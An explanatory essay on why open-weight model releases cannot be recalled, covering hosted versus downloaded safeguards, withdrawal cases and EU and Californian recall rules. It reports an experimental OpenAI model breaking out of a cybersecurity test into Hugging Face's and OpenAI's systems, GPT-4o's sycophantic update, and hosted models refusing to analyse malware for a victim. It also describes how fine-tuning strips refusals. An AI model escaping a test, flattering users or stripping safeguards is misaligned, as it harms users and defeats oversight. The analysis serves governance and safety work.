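# Why Released AI Model Weights Cannot Be Taken Back, and What Follows for Safety Measures

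## What a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model does, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China publish the weights of leading models, and Meta, Amazon and OpenAI in the United States have published some of theirs. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models on servers it controls and sells access through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the models. A model that users can reach only in this way is called a hosted model.

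The difference matters for safety because a developer takes many of its precautions after release, on its own equipment, but a downloaded copy runs on someone else's. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". The developer cannot recall a downloaded copy, correct it or see how people use it.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

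A stored language model is a long list of numbers with a short recipe for combining them. The list for Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion numbers, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). At one byte per number, the list takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

A model's weights start out as more or less random numbers, which training adjusts. The developer's software runs a passage of text through the model, has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one), scores the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each step replaces a weight *w* with *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as that weight grows, and η is a small step size. Developers of large models repeat this over trillions of tokens, at great expense, and someone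 who downloads the weights gets the result without paying for the training.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from a finished model and uses much less data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety tuning. They train the model on examples that pair harmful requests with refusals until a refusal is its likely reply.

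*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first, large round of training, before safety tuning, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. A safety-tuned model may well still contain information it refuses to give. The model learned to refuse through the update rule above, and anyone who has the weights can apply the same rule with different examples.

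### One harmful request in two systems

Suppose someone asks for a working program that will break into a hospital's network and encrypt the patient records.

If the model is hosted, the request travels over the internet to a data centre. The weights stay there, and the user only ever receives text. Services differ in how many layers of protection they run, but a well-defended one handles the request roughly like this:

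1. **Account check.** The service confirms which customer is asking. For sensitive uses it may want proof of identity, the "know your customer" practice that banks follow.
2. **Input filter.** A separate program, often a smaller AI model, classifies the request and can block it before the main model receives it.
3. **The safety-tuned model.** If the request gets through, the servers turn it into tokens, run them through the weights, and produce a reply one token at a time. Safety tuning makes a refusal likely.
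4. **Output filter.** Another classifier checks the reply and can stop it.
5. **Log.** The service keeps a record. Staff can later notice, for instance, that one customer has split the job into a dozen innocent-looking questions, and close the account.

Anthropic automatically screens queries to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut accounts down, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

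Each of these layers can fail. Casper and colleagues note that carefully worded prompts (jailbreaks) can draw harmful answers from both hosted and open-weight models. Researchers have also stripped the protections from a hosted model through the fine-tuning service its developer sold. But Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer of a hosted model can detect that kind of attack and cut off the attacker. The developer can also fix the weakness for everyone.

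When the same request goes to a downloaded model, only one of the five layers remains, the safety-tuned model itself. The copy holder, meaning anyone who has a copy of the weights on equipment they control, has downloaded the files from a public repository such as Hugging Face and loaded them into a computer's memory. A program, usually free, does the same arithmetic that the data centre would have done. The request never leaves the machine, which doesn't need an internet connection. There is no account to check, and any log belongs to the copy holder.

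A developer can publish filters alongside the weights. Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing, but they call the filters trivial to disable. A weights file is data, and whoever holds a copy chooses the program that reads it, so a filter outside the weights runs only if the copy holder lets it.

The copy holder can also remove the one remaining layer, the model's refusals, by fine-tuning, which takes a few hundred dollars of computing by Toh and Jain's reading of the published experiments. The copy holder also decides what the model can access. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, says in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026) that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the surrounding software that lets a model run code or open files and so act by itself.

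Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs a copy and charges for access. Such a company may filter and log use as strictly as any developer, but it decides whether to do so, and a customer who dislikes its rules can switch to another host or run the model on a rented server.

### The controls, one by one

According to Toh and Jain, the developer of a hosted model can, after release, monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these abilities for that copy. The table sorts them into five groups.

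| Control | Hosted model | Copy that someone has downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Update | One change on the servers reaches every user | The developer can publish a new version, and the copy holder may ignore it |
| Restrict | The developer blocks some uses, caps volume, and reserves some abilities for vetted customers | Licence terms still apply in law, but nothing in the copy enforces them |
| Monitor | The developer can examine requests and replies | The developer sees only what the copy holder chooses to share |
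| Suspend an account | The developer cuts off one user and leaves the rest alone | There is no account |
| Withdraw | The developer switches the model off for everyone | The developer can take down its own download page, and the copy goes on working |

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators then found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two.

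A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over the copies but keeps control of its own service. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on 23 October 2026 that Moonshot's model had appeared on the company's API that day, with the weights promised by 4 November. For those twelve days, Moonshot could have corrected the model or switched it off for everyone. Now that the weights are out, it can do so only for customers of its own service.

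### Open source, licences and partner access

Newspapers and companies often call these models "open source", which overstates what the developer has shared. Anyone can read the source code of open-source software and rebuild the program from it. The nearest equivalent for a model is the weights together with the training data and code, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses the term in this sense. Its examples are Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from the institute Ai2 and SmolLM from Hugging Face. It classes Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open weights only, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia publishes part of the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none supplied the account of its training data that the definition requires.

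The distinction is important for science, since nobody can reproduce a model from its weights alone. It makes little difference to the loss of control, because the weights are enough to run a model, fine-tune it and pass it on.

Public release is also only one way to give outsiders access to a model. Toh and Jain describe arrangements ranging from a fully closed model, through hosted access and downloadable weights, to full openness. In between are gated downloads, where a developer approves each applicant, and private agreements to share the weights with a named partner. An approved recipient has the same technical powers as anyone else with a copy. The developer still knows who received the files and has a contract to enforce against them, but both are much less useful once a recipient passes the files on.

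A licence on a public download is even weaker. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the models were still used for Chinese military purposes. They conclude that access to the weights is a more pressing governance concern than the licence's wording.

### Why people want the weights

Many of the benefits of open weights come from the developer's loss of control, shown in the right-hand column of the table. A hospital can use the model on patient notes without the developer being able to read them. Because the developer cannot force an update, a researcher can repeat last year's experiment on exactly the same model. A business that holds the weights need not worry that its supplier will retire the model or refuse to serve it. The trade-off is hard because restoring the developer's controls would take away some of these benefits.

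Research is probably the benefit of open weights that bears most directly on safety. Outsiders with the weights can examine a model's internal activity and test what fine-tuning does to it, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Open weights can also help defenders against cyberattacks. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models to investigate, but their safety restrictions led them to refuse to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. This is one incident, but it shows that a hosted model's filters and refusals can obstruct the victim of an attack as well as the attacker.

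A more everyday reason to want open weights is that people can adapt them to their own needs. People's Daily's *China homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), from the Chinese state press, describes a display manufacturer, BOE, that built a model for its factories from open-weight models and its own production data. It also describes a model for Southeast Asian languages, released in Singapore and based on Alibaba's Qwen. Mozilla mentions farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone, so it works without a signal, which a hosted model cannot do.

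Open-weight models can also undercut closed ones on price. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), gave list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 had beaten Fable 5 in a test of web page design, but that test is narrow, and list prices don't include the cost of running a model oneself. In Mozilla's survey of developers, infrastructure or computing costs were the most commonly named challenge, at 27%, and open models reached production use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

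The political argument for open models is that they reduce dependence on a few suppliers. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest case for them, according to *Media Monitor*. Developers also have commercial reasons. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko argues that publishing the weights could bring the model to many more users than Moonshot's own machines could serve (*China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026).

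Even prominent sceptics do not oppose open-weights models entirely. Nvidia organised a statement in support of open AI in July 2026, which 77 organisations signed and Anthropic did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reported.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

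The strongest model available to the public is still a hosted one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models' scores on 3 December 2026 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a hosted model had reached about three months before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 two days after its weights were released.

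Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. The main ones are Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the top ten by volume in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to hundreds of models, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. The count covers only OpenRouter traffic, so it leaves out the big American developers' direct customers and everyone who runs a model privately.

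American companies do publish large models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling from the startup Thinking Machines Lab. But most American open releases above 100 billion weights in the first seven months of 2026 were derivatives of Chinese models, made by altering their released weights. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported this in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, citing a Hugging Face report. The same report found that, among models of known size, those above 100 billion weights account for about 1% of downloads and those below one billion for 83%. Alibaba's Qwen family, which comes in many sizes, has more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网.

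## In what sense release is irreversible

Writers on open weights often call release irreversible but mean different things by it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists an "inability to rescind model access" among the properties of open-weight models. 404 Media, in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, wrote that a language model Microsoft withdrew in 2024 "effectively can never be removed from the internet". U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta that open models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

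Statements like these run three claims together:

- Nobody can delete every existing copy.
- Nobody can reduce access to the model.
- Nobody can undo the consequences of the release.

It is nearly always impossible to delete every copy of a popular model once its weights are released. Developers and download sites can often make the model a good deal harder to find, though. Whether anyone can undo the consequences depends on the harm, and hosted models can also cause harm that can't be undone. Confusing these three issues leads to bad decisions. For example, a developer that can't delete every copy might wrongly conclude that taking down its download page is pointless.

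### Deleting every copy

If a developer asks all *n* holders of a copy of a model to delete it, and each complies independently with probability *d*, the chance that no copy survives is *d*ⁿ. With 1,000 holders and 99% compliance, which is far more than a developer could expect from strangers, that chance is about 1 in 23,000, and ten copies would survive on average.

| Copy holders | Chance that no copy survives, *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.99 | *d* = 0.999 |
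|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | 0.004% | 37% |

A developer that notices a mistake while only ten people have the files has a real chance of getting them all back, but it has no such chance with a popular model. Download counts overstate the number of holders, because one person's software may fetch the same files many times. But even if only one in a hundred of gpt-oss-120b's three million monthly downloads left a lasting copy, one month would add 30,000 holders.

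The assumption of independence isn't realistic, because a court order or a frightening news story would prompt many holders to delete their copies at once. If they all acted together, the chance of complete deletion would be *d* rather than *d*ⁿ. But with or without independence, the chance that everyone deletes can't be higher than the chance that the least willing holder does. One holder determined to keep the model reduces that chance to zero, and can then make new copies for everyone else.

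Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models as torrents, files that users' computers pass directly to one another without a central server. The site advertises that nobody can ever take its links down. That is an exaggeration, since a torrent stops working if everyone stops sharing it, but one person sharing it is enough to keep it working.

### Reducing access

A surviving copy is useful only to people who can find it and run it. Casper and colleagues write that ending service can make a model "much less accessible", although it can't reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they have.

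Removing a model's well-known download pages can reduce its use even though private copies remain, because people differ in how much effort they will make to find another copy. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people want to use an image generator. Of these, 900 will spend five minutes looking for it, 90 will spend an evening, and 10 will keep looking for as long as it takes. If the download pages disappear and finding another copy takes an hour, the model loses 900 of its 1,000 users. In practice, most people reach a model through a handful of places, such as a search result, a link in a tutorial, or a program that fetches the files by name.

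After Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted some models that generate the likenesses of real people, volunteers uploaded copies to Hugging Face under names like "Test model". 404 Media found that searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name did not turn up the copies. To find one, a user had to know about a separate index the volunteers had built, then enter the model's old name, old link or hash (a fingerprint calculated from the file). The copies survived, but someone who was just curious would probably never have found them.

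Most of the people this kind of obstacle stops are not the ones a developer fears most. A state intelligence service or an organised criminal group will spend the hour it takes to get past it. Reducing access therefore helps most against harms that come from large numbers of casual users, and much less against harms that need only one capable person.

Casual users don't need the weights themselves if somebody else runs the model for them. In late 2023, the analytics firm Graphika found dozens of "undressing" services, many of them built on open-source image generators, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Customers upload a photograph and pay by credit card. These services are easier to act against than a file on a private disk because they need customers to find them and a payment company to process the payments. The article calls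 for cutting off both.

Taking down one model also does little if close substitutes stay up. In November 2026, Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, had counted more than 6,500 models on the platform in July with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safety restrictions. Many of those models stayed up after the November removal. A rival developer's release can also provide a substitute.

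### Undoing the consequences

Some harms stop when people stop using the model. The senators' letter to Meta gives the example of a message from someone posing as a son who needs money. If a fraudster loses the model that writes these messages, the messages stop, and a bank may be able to refund some victims.

Sexual images of children are at the other extreme. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, examined more than 11,000 AI-generated images that users had posted to one dark-web forum in a month and judged nearly 3,000 criminal. Some offenders make new images of children whose abuse others had already photographed. If every copy of the model vanished, all these images would still exist. Strangers hold the files, so the deletion arithmetic also applies to the images.

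Many harms are only partly reversible. A newspaper can correct a false accusation, but not everyone who read the accusation will read the correction. A company can repair a hacked network, but it can't make the thief forget the stolen records.

Irreversible harm is not unique to open weights. When OpenAI rolled back its flattering version of GPT-4o, it stopped that version from giving more bad advice, but it couldn't reverse what people had already done on that advice. Conversely, thousands of copies of a model may survive and do no harm. The fact that nobody can delete the copies therefore doesn't establish that the damage is permanent. That also depends on what people do with the copies and whether anyone can repair any resulting harm.

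### Four withdrawals

Meta's language model LLaMA leaked before Meta had decided to release it to the public. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the model to researchers who applied for it and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a torrent link on the message board 4chan. Users soon put the files on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

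One of those requests is public. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, asked GitHub to remove a project called llama-dl on copyright grounds. GitHub applied the notice to the project's whole network of 403 repositories, including other users' copies. This reduced access on one of the world's main sites for sharing code, but a notice to GitHub has no effect on a torrent, and in June the two senators still described the model as available to anyone in the world. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta said after the leak that it would continue its open research practices.

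Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, thought the result was worse than either open or closed release. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, he described the model as "relatively closed to the public at large, but accessible to every malicious actor" who looked for it. This is a serious objection to relying on inconvenience, because obstacles also deter honest people, including researchers who might have found the model's faults. The objection is weaker where casual users are the problem, as with the undressing services.

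Researchers at Microsoft's Asian laboratory deliberately published the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024, then took it down within hours, saying they had "accidentally missed" a safety test. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to an extract posted on Slashdot from The Information's report. The researchers withdrew the model because the test was missing, not because they had found the model to be dangerous.

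Several people who had downloaded the files in those few hours uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The hosting company OctoAI had put the model on its own servers at almost the same time as Microsoft was withdrawing it, and offered it to the public through a web page, so people could try WizardLM-2 without downloading anything or owning a powerful computer. By late May there was also a derivative of the smaller version that was less likely to refuse requests. Featherless AI's *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated* (2024) offers it through a hosting service. Of the four cases, this one is the best evidence that speed isn't enough, because Microsoft acted within hours and still failed to recover the copies or keep the public from using the model.

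Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, had been public for about two years when its original page was taken down. In December 2023, Stanford researchers had reported that LAION, a huge index of online images used to train the model, included sexual images of children. LAION's organisers withdrew the index and published a cleaned version eight months later. Cleaning the index did not change models already trained on it, and David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn too.

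On 29 August 2024, the model's creator, Runway, removed it from Hugging Face. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Critics who had asked both companies about the model shortly before think their questions prompted the removal. Hugging Face said only that it had not taken the page down. The model stayed on Civitai, along with hundreds of derivatives.

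The removal caused some trouble, but users who asked for help could get past it once they had an answer. Dhruv Nair warned users of a popular software library that it relied on the deleted page for some settings, so loading certain files would fail unless they had a saved copy or named another source. When aki0327 asked for help on Hugging Face's forum in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, the reply gave the address of another Hugging Face page with the same content.

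Download figures give a rough idea of the effect. IEEE Spectrum reported more than six million downloads from Runway's page in the month before it disappeared. The replacement page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, showed 3.77 million at one point and 2.36 million later. These counters normally cover about a month, so downloads from the main page seem to have fallen more than a third below the original figure, and later more than half below it. Some of the drop is surely due to people moving to newer models, and some users will have gone to other copies. The figures are consistent with a modest loss of casual users but can't establish one. They do show that the removal didn't make the model hard to get.

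Google's case involved Gemma, a family of small open-weight models. In the autumn of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had answered a question about her by inventing a rape allegation, with links to nonexistent news articles, according to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. It said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use it had never intended. Gemma stayed available through Google's API, TechCrunch reported.

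In a letter included in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), the senator replied that the model "has not been contained" because developers had already taken the weights and built them into hundreds of applications. She said more than 200 million people had downloaded it, though that figure is more likely a count of downloads. By removing the model from one website, Google had closed the route that casual users took, and the step was probably effective for that purpose. But Blackburn wanted the model to stop producing false accusations anywhere, which the removal could not achieve. She also demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them. That would have worked for Gemini, which Google hosts, but not for the Gemma weights that others held.

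### Large and obsolete models

Anyone can store Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights, but running the model at a useful speed means holding them in the fast memory of specialised chips. At 80 gigabytes per chip, the weights alone fill 35 chips. Hardly anyone owns such a machine, so most users depend on companies that host the model. If those companies dropped it, access would fall sharply even though every stored copy survived. The remaining users would be governments, large firms and well-funded criminals.

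This hardware barrier also tends to fall with time. An early user of the leaked LLaMA needed about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory to run the smallest version, which has seven billion weights, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released free software for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. A developer that relies on a model's size to limit access is assuming that the model will stay hard to run for as long as copies exist, even as computers and software change.

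If a model is dangerous because of how capable it is, it may hardly matter that nobody can recall it once newer models do everything better. A mediocre hacking assistant from 2023 adds little to the risk from what anyone can download in 2026.

Newer models do not replace an old one for people who want it because it has fewer restrictions. On Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page, a person who keeps an archive copy of the model describes it as "several major generational upgrades behind". Yet when Runway withdrew it, it was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, and Stanford researchers had found that it was the most popular model for making explicit images. Stability AI, which paid for the computing power to train it, says that later versions have stronger safeguards against child abuse images. Those safeguards give an offender a reason to stay with the old version. Other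 people have harmless reasons to prefer an old model. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a user asked for the return of that model, which had also been withdrawn, because its pictures looked more artistic and less polished than those of its successors. Another user replied with links to copies.

### Leaks, theft and copying through outputs

A developer can lose control of its weights without deciding to publish them. When it shares them with a limited group, as Meta did with LLaMA, the chance of a leak can be calculated much like the chance of deletion. If *m* people receive the files and each independently leaks them with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ. With 500 recipients and a 0.2% risk for each, that comes to 63%. The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, which is *m*, and how it had vetted them, which affects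 *p*.

Someone who steals a hosted model's weights will not delete them on request, even immediately after the theft. But the thief may want to keep the weights secret, because publishing them would reveal the theft and help competitors. Access then stays limited, perhaps to a single government or gang, and the developer may not know that another copy exists.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model only as long as its security keeps the weights from being stolen. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone took model weights in that breach, but it shows that intruders can get inside a leading developer's systems, which a thief would need to do first.

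A rival can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's service that could have made distillation cheaper by letting outsiders move reasoning from one model to another. OpenAI could withdraw the original model completely by shutting it down, because no copy of its weights would remain in public hands. But the rival's model would keep whatever it had learned from the answers, and OpenAI could not recall that model's weights if the rival published them.

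## Patches and recall orders

OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update shows how a developer corrects a hosted model. The company gave the timeline in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025):

- On Thursday 24 April 2025, the company began sending the update to ChatGPT users. It finished on Friday.
- Over the weekend, staff watched usage and read feedback. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong.
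- Late on Sunday night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the service places ahead of every conversation.
- On Monday they began putting the previous version back, which took about 24 hours.

The prompt change was quick because it did not change the model's weights. The rollback then replaced those weights with an earlier version. Neither step repaired the update, and OpenAI was still testing fixes when it announced the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. A developer that controls the servers can withdraw a faulty update before it knows how to fix it.

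OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Tests before release had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and the fault became clear only in real use.

If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to have the same fault, OpenAI could have trained and published a corrected version, but each copy holder would have had to hear about it, download some 65 gigabytes, test the new version and swap it in. OpenAI could also have recommended a new system prompt, but the copy holder decides what the prompt says. It couldn't have required copy holders to adopt either, because it released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants irrevocable rights to use and share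 it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges this loss of control, which is why OpenAI tried fine-tuning the model for biological and cyber attacks itself before release. It concluded that even the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high risk.

Central control also lets a bad update spread quickly. The flattering update reached ChatGPT's users within two days, and OpenAI hadn't announced it because it expected the change to be subtle. People who run gpt-oss-120b on their own machines get an update only if they choose to, which is a safety benefit for a hospital that has spent months checking one version.

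### How far the comparison with software goes

Developers of open-source software can't recall old versions either. In December 2021, the maintainers of Log4j, a logging component used in a vast number of programs, fixed a flaw that let attackers take over servers. In 2022, the US Cyber Safety Review Board predicted that vulnerable copies would stay in use for many years, perhaps a decade or longer. Much of the world still relies on open-source software, so the survival of faulty copies is not a sufficient argument against publishing weights.

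A model is harder to patch than a program. A software fix often changes only a few lines, which another programmer can read. Correcting a model usually means training it further, which slightly changes a great many weights, and nobody can tell by reading the weights what else has changed. In one update to GPT-4o, changes that had each looked beneficial did harm when combined.

Derivatives are harder to patch than the original model. Suppose a developer releases weights *w*, and a company fine-tunes them to get *w* + *d*. The developer then publishes corrected weights, *w* + *c*. The company can calculate *w* + *d* + *c*, but the two changes may interfere with each other, so it has to test the result or repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected model. Many owners of Qwen's 170,000 derivatives would probably not do this work to fix a minor fault.

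A published fix can also help attackers. Programmers often publish a correction before users receive the updated program, and attackers can work out the flaw from the correction. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such corrections for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Model developers would face a similar problem if they announced a hidden trigger phrase, because attackers could then type it into copies that nobody had updated.

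### Who wants the fix

Software patching works as well as it does mainly because an unpatched program endangers its owner. Some model faults also endanger whoever holds a copy of the model, but others let the holder hurt someone else, and a holder who wants to do that has no reason to install the fix.

| Fault | Who is likely to suffer | Does the copy holder want a fix? |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes insecure code | The copy holder, whose programs become easier to break into, and their customers | Yes |
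| The model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off | The copy holder and their customers | Yes, once they know about it |
| The model invents facts | People who rely on the answers, or the person described | Usually |
| The model flatters users or encourages self-harm | Users, who may not be the copy holder | It depends on whether users complain, leave or sue |
| The model helps with cyberattacks or weapons | Strangers | An attacker doesn't |
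| The model makes sexual images of real people | The people depicted | Those who use it for this don't |

Suppose 30,000 people have copies of a model, 30 of them are criminals, and 95% of the 30,000 install every update. A fix for insecure code reduces the number of people exposed from 30,000 to 1,500. A fix that makes the model refuse to help with attacks doesn't reach any of the criminals, because all 30 are among the 5% who decline updates. If 99% installed updates, the first fix would protect another 1,200 people, but the second still wouldn't stop any of the criminals.

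For the top two rows of the table, a developer of open weights is in much the same position as a software developer. It can publish a warning and a corrected version, and most serious users will act on them. Backdoors are the harder of the two problems. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which gives any participant a chance to insert a backdoor. If the maker of a derivative inserted it, the original developer has nothing to correct, and the copy holder must find a clean version.

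The middle rows depend on who holds the copy. A company that runs a flattering model for teenagers may find that flattery keeps them talking, which gives it less reason to update than someone who takes the model's advice themselves. Regulators and courts can therefore do more in the company's case than a patch notice can.

In the bottom rows, an attacker wants the model because of what the public considers a fault. Even honest users may turn down a version that refuses more, as Hugging Face would have had reason to do while investigating its break-in.

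The public still has some defence, because somebody can often fix the target of an attack instead of the model. An attack on a flaw in Firefox stops working once the browser has updated, however many copies of GLM 5.3 survive. Lee's experiment shows that the update has to arrive quickly. Some targets, though, have no patch. *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) argues that later safety work doesn't reach earlier models, and that their biological capabilities will be as deadly in 2035 as they are now. The biological claim is probably too strong, since vaccines and screening of DNA orders may improve by then, but those improvements take years, while a browser update takes days or weeks.

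### The European Commission's power to order a recall

The broadest recall power over AI models is in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Its Article 93, as the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, says the Commission may make three kinds of request to providers of general-purpose models "where necessary and appropriate":

- to comply with the Act's obligations on such providers, set out in Articles 53 and 54;
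- to reduce risks, if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

A provider must comply with the Commission's request or risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, which companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour. It treats withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures, but the wording of the third item doesn't limit them to models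 with systemic risk.

Article 93 can apply to a model even if its weights are released for free. The Act's definition of making a model available on the market covers supply "in return for payment or free of charge", provided the supply is part of a commercial activity (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*). Alibaba or OpenAI would have trouble arguing that their releases aren't part of a commercial activity, but a hobbyist's upload may well fall outside the definition.

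The Act is less clear about how much a recall would require. Article 3 defines recalling an AI system as any measure *aiming* to get it back, take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawal is any measure aiming to stop a system in the supply chain from becoming available. The Act defines these terms only for AI systems, not for models. If the same meaning carries over, a developer of open weights could comply by closing its download page, telling the hosting companies it knows of and asking users to delete their copies, even if thousands of copies survived. Article 93 also applies to providers, so the Commission couldn't use it to order a private person to erase a hard drive.

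The Commission has only been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An amending law that July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left Article 93 unchanged but added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. According to the reasons given for the ban, a provider should take corrective measures if people get round its system's safeguards, but only measures that are reasonable given its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". EU lawmakers have therefore accepted that a developer who has given up control can't have the same duty to fix problems as one who has kept it. This is realistic, but it also means that a developer can reduce its later duties by publishing the weights. The law has to make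 up for that with stricter duties before release, and the ban does apply to systems placed on the market without adequate safeguards.

Christoph doubts that the Commission's AI Office has enough staff for the job. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### California's shutdown duty and current US rules

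California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown".

Developers of open models objected to early drafts of the bill because they couldn't switch off other people's copies. The final text defined a full shutdown as halting the model's training, the model itself and its derivatives, but it covered the model and derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer". A company that had published its weights could have met the duty by shutting down its own servers on request, while every downloaded copy kept working. The change removed a demand that developers couldn't meet, but it left the shutdown duty with almost no effect on open-weight models. The bill's duties to test models and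 guard against serious harm before release would still have applied to those models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. As enacted, it does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

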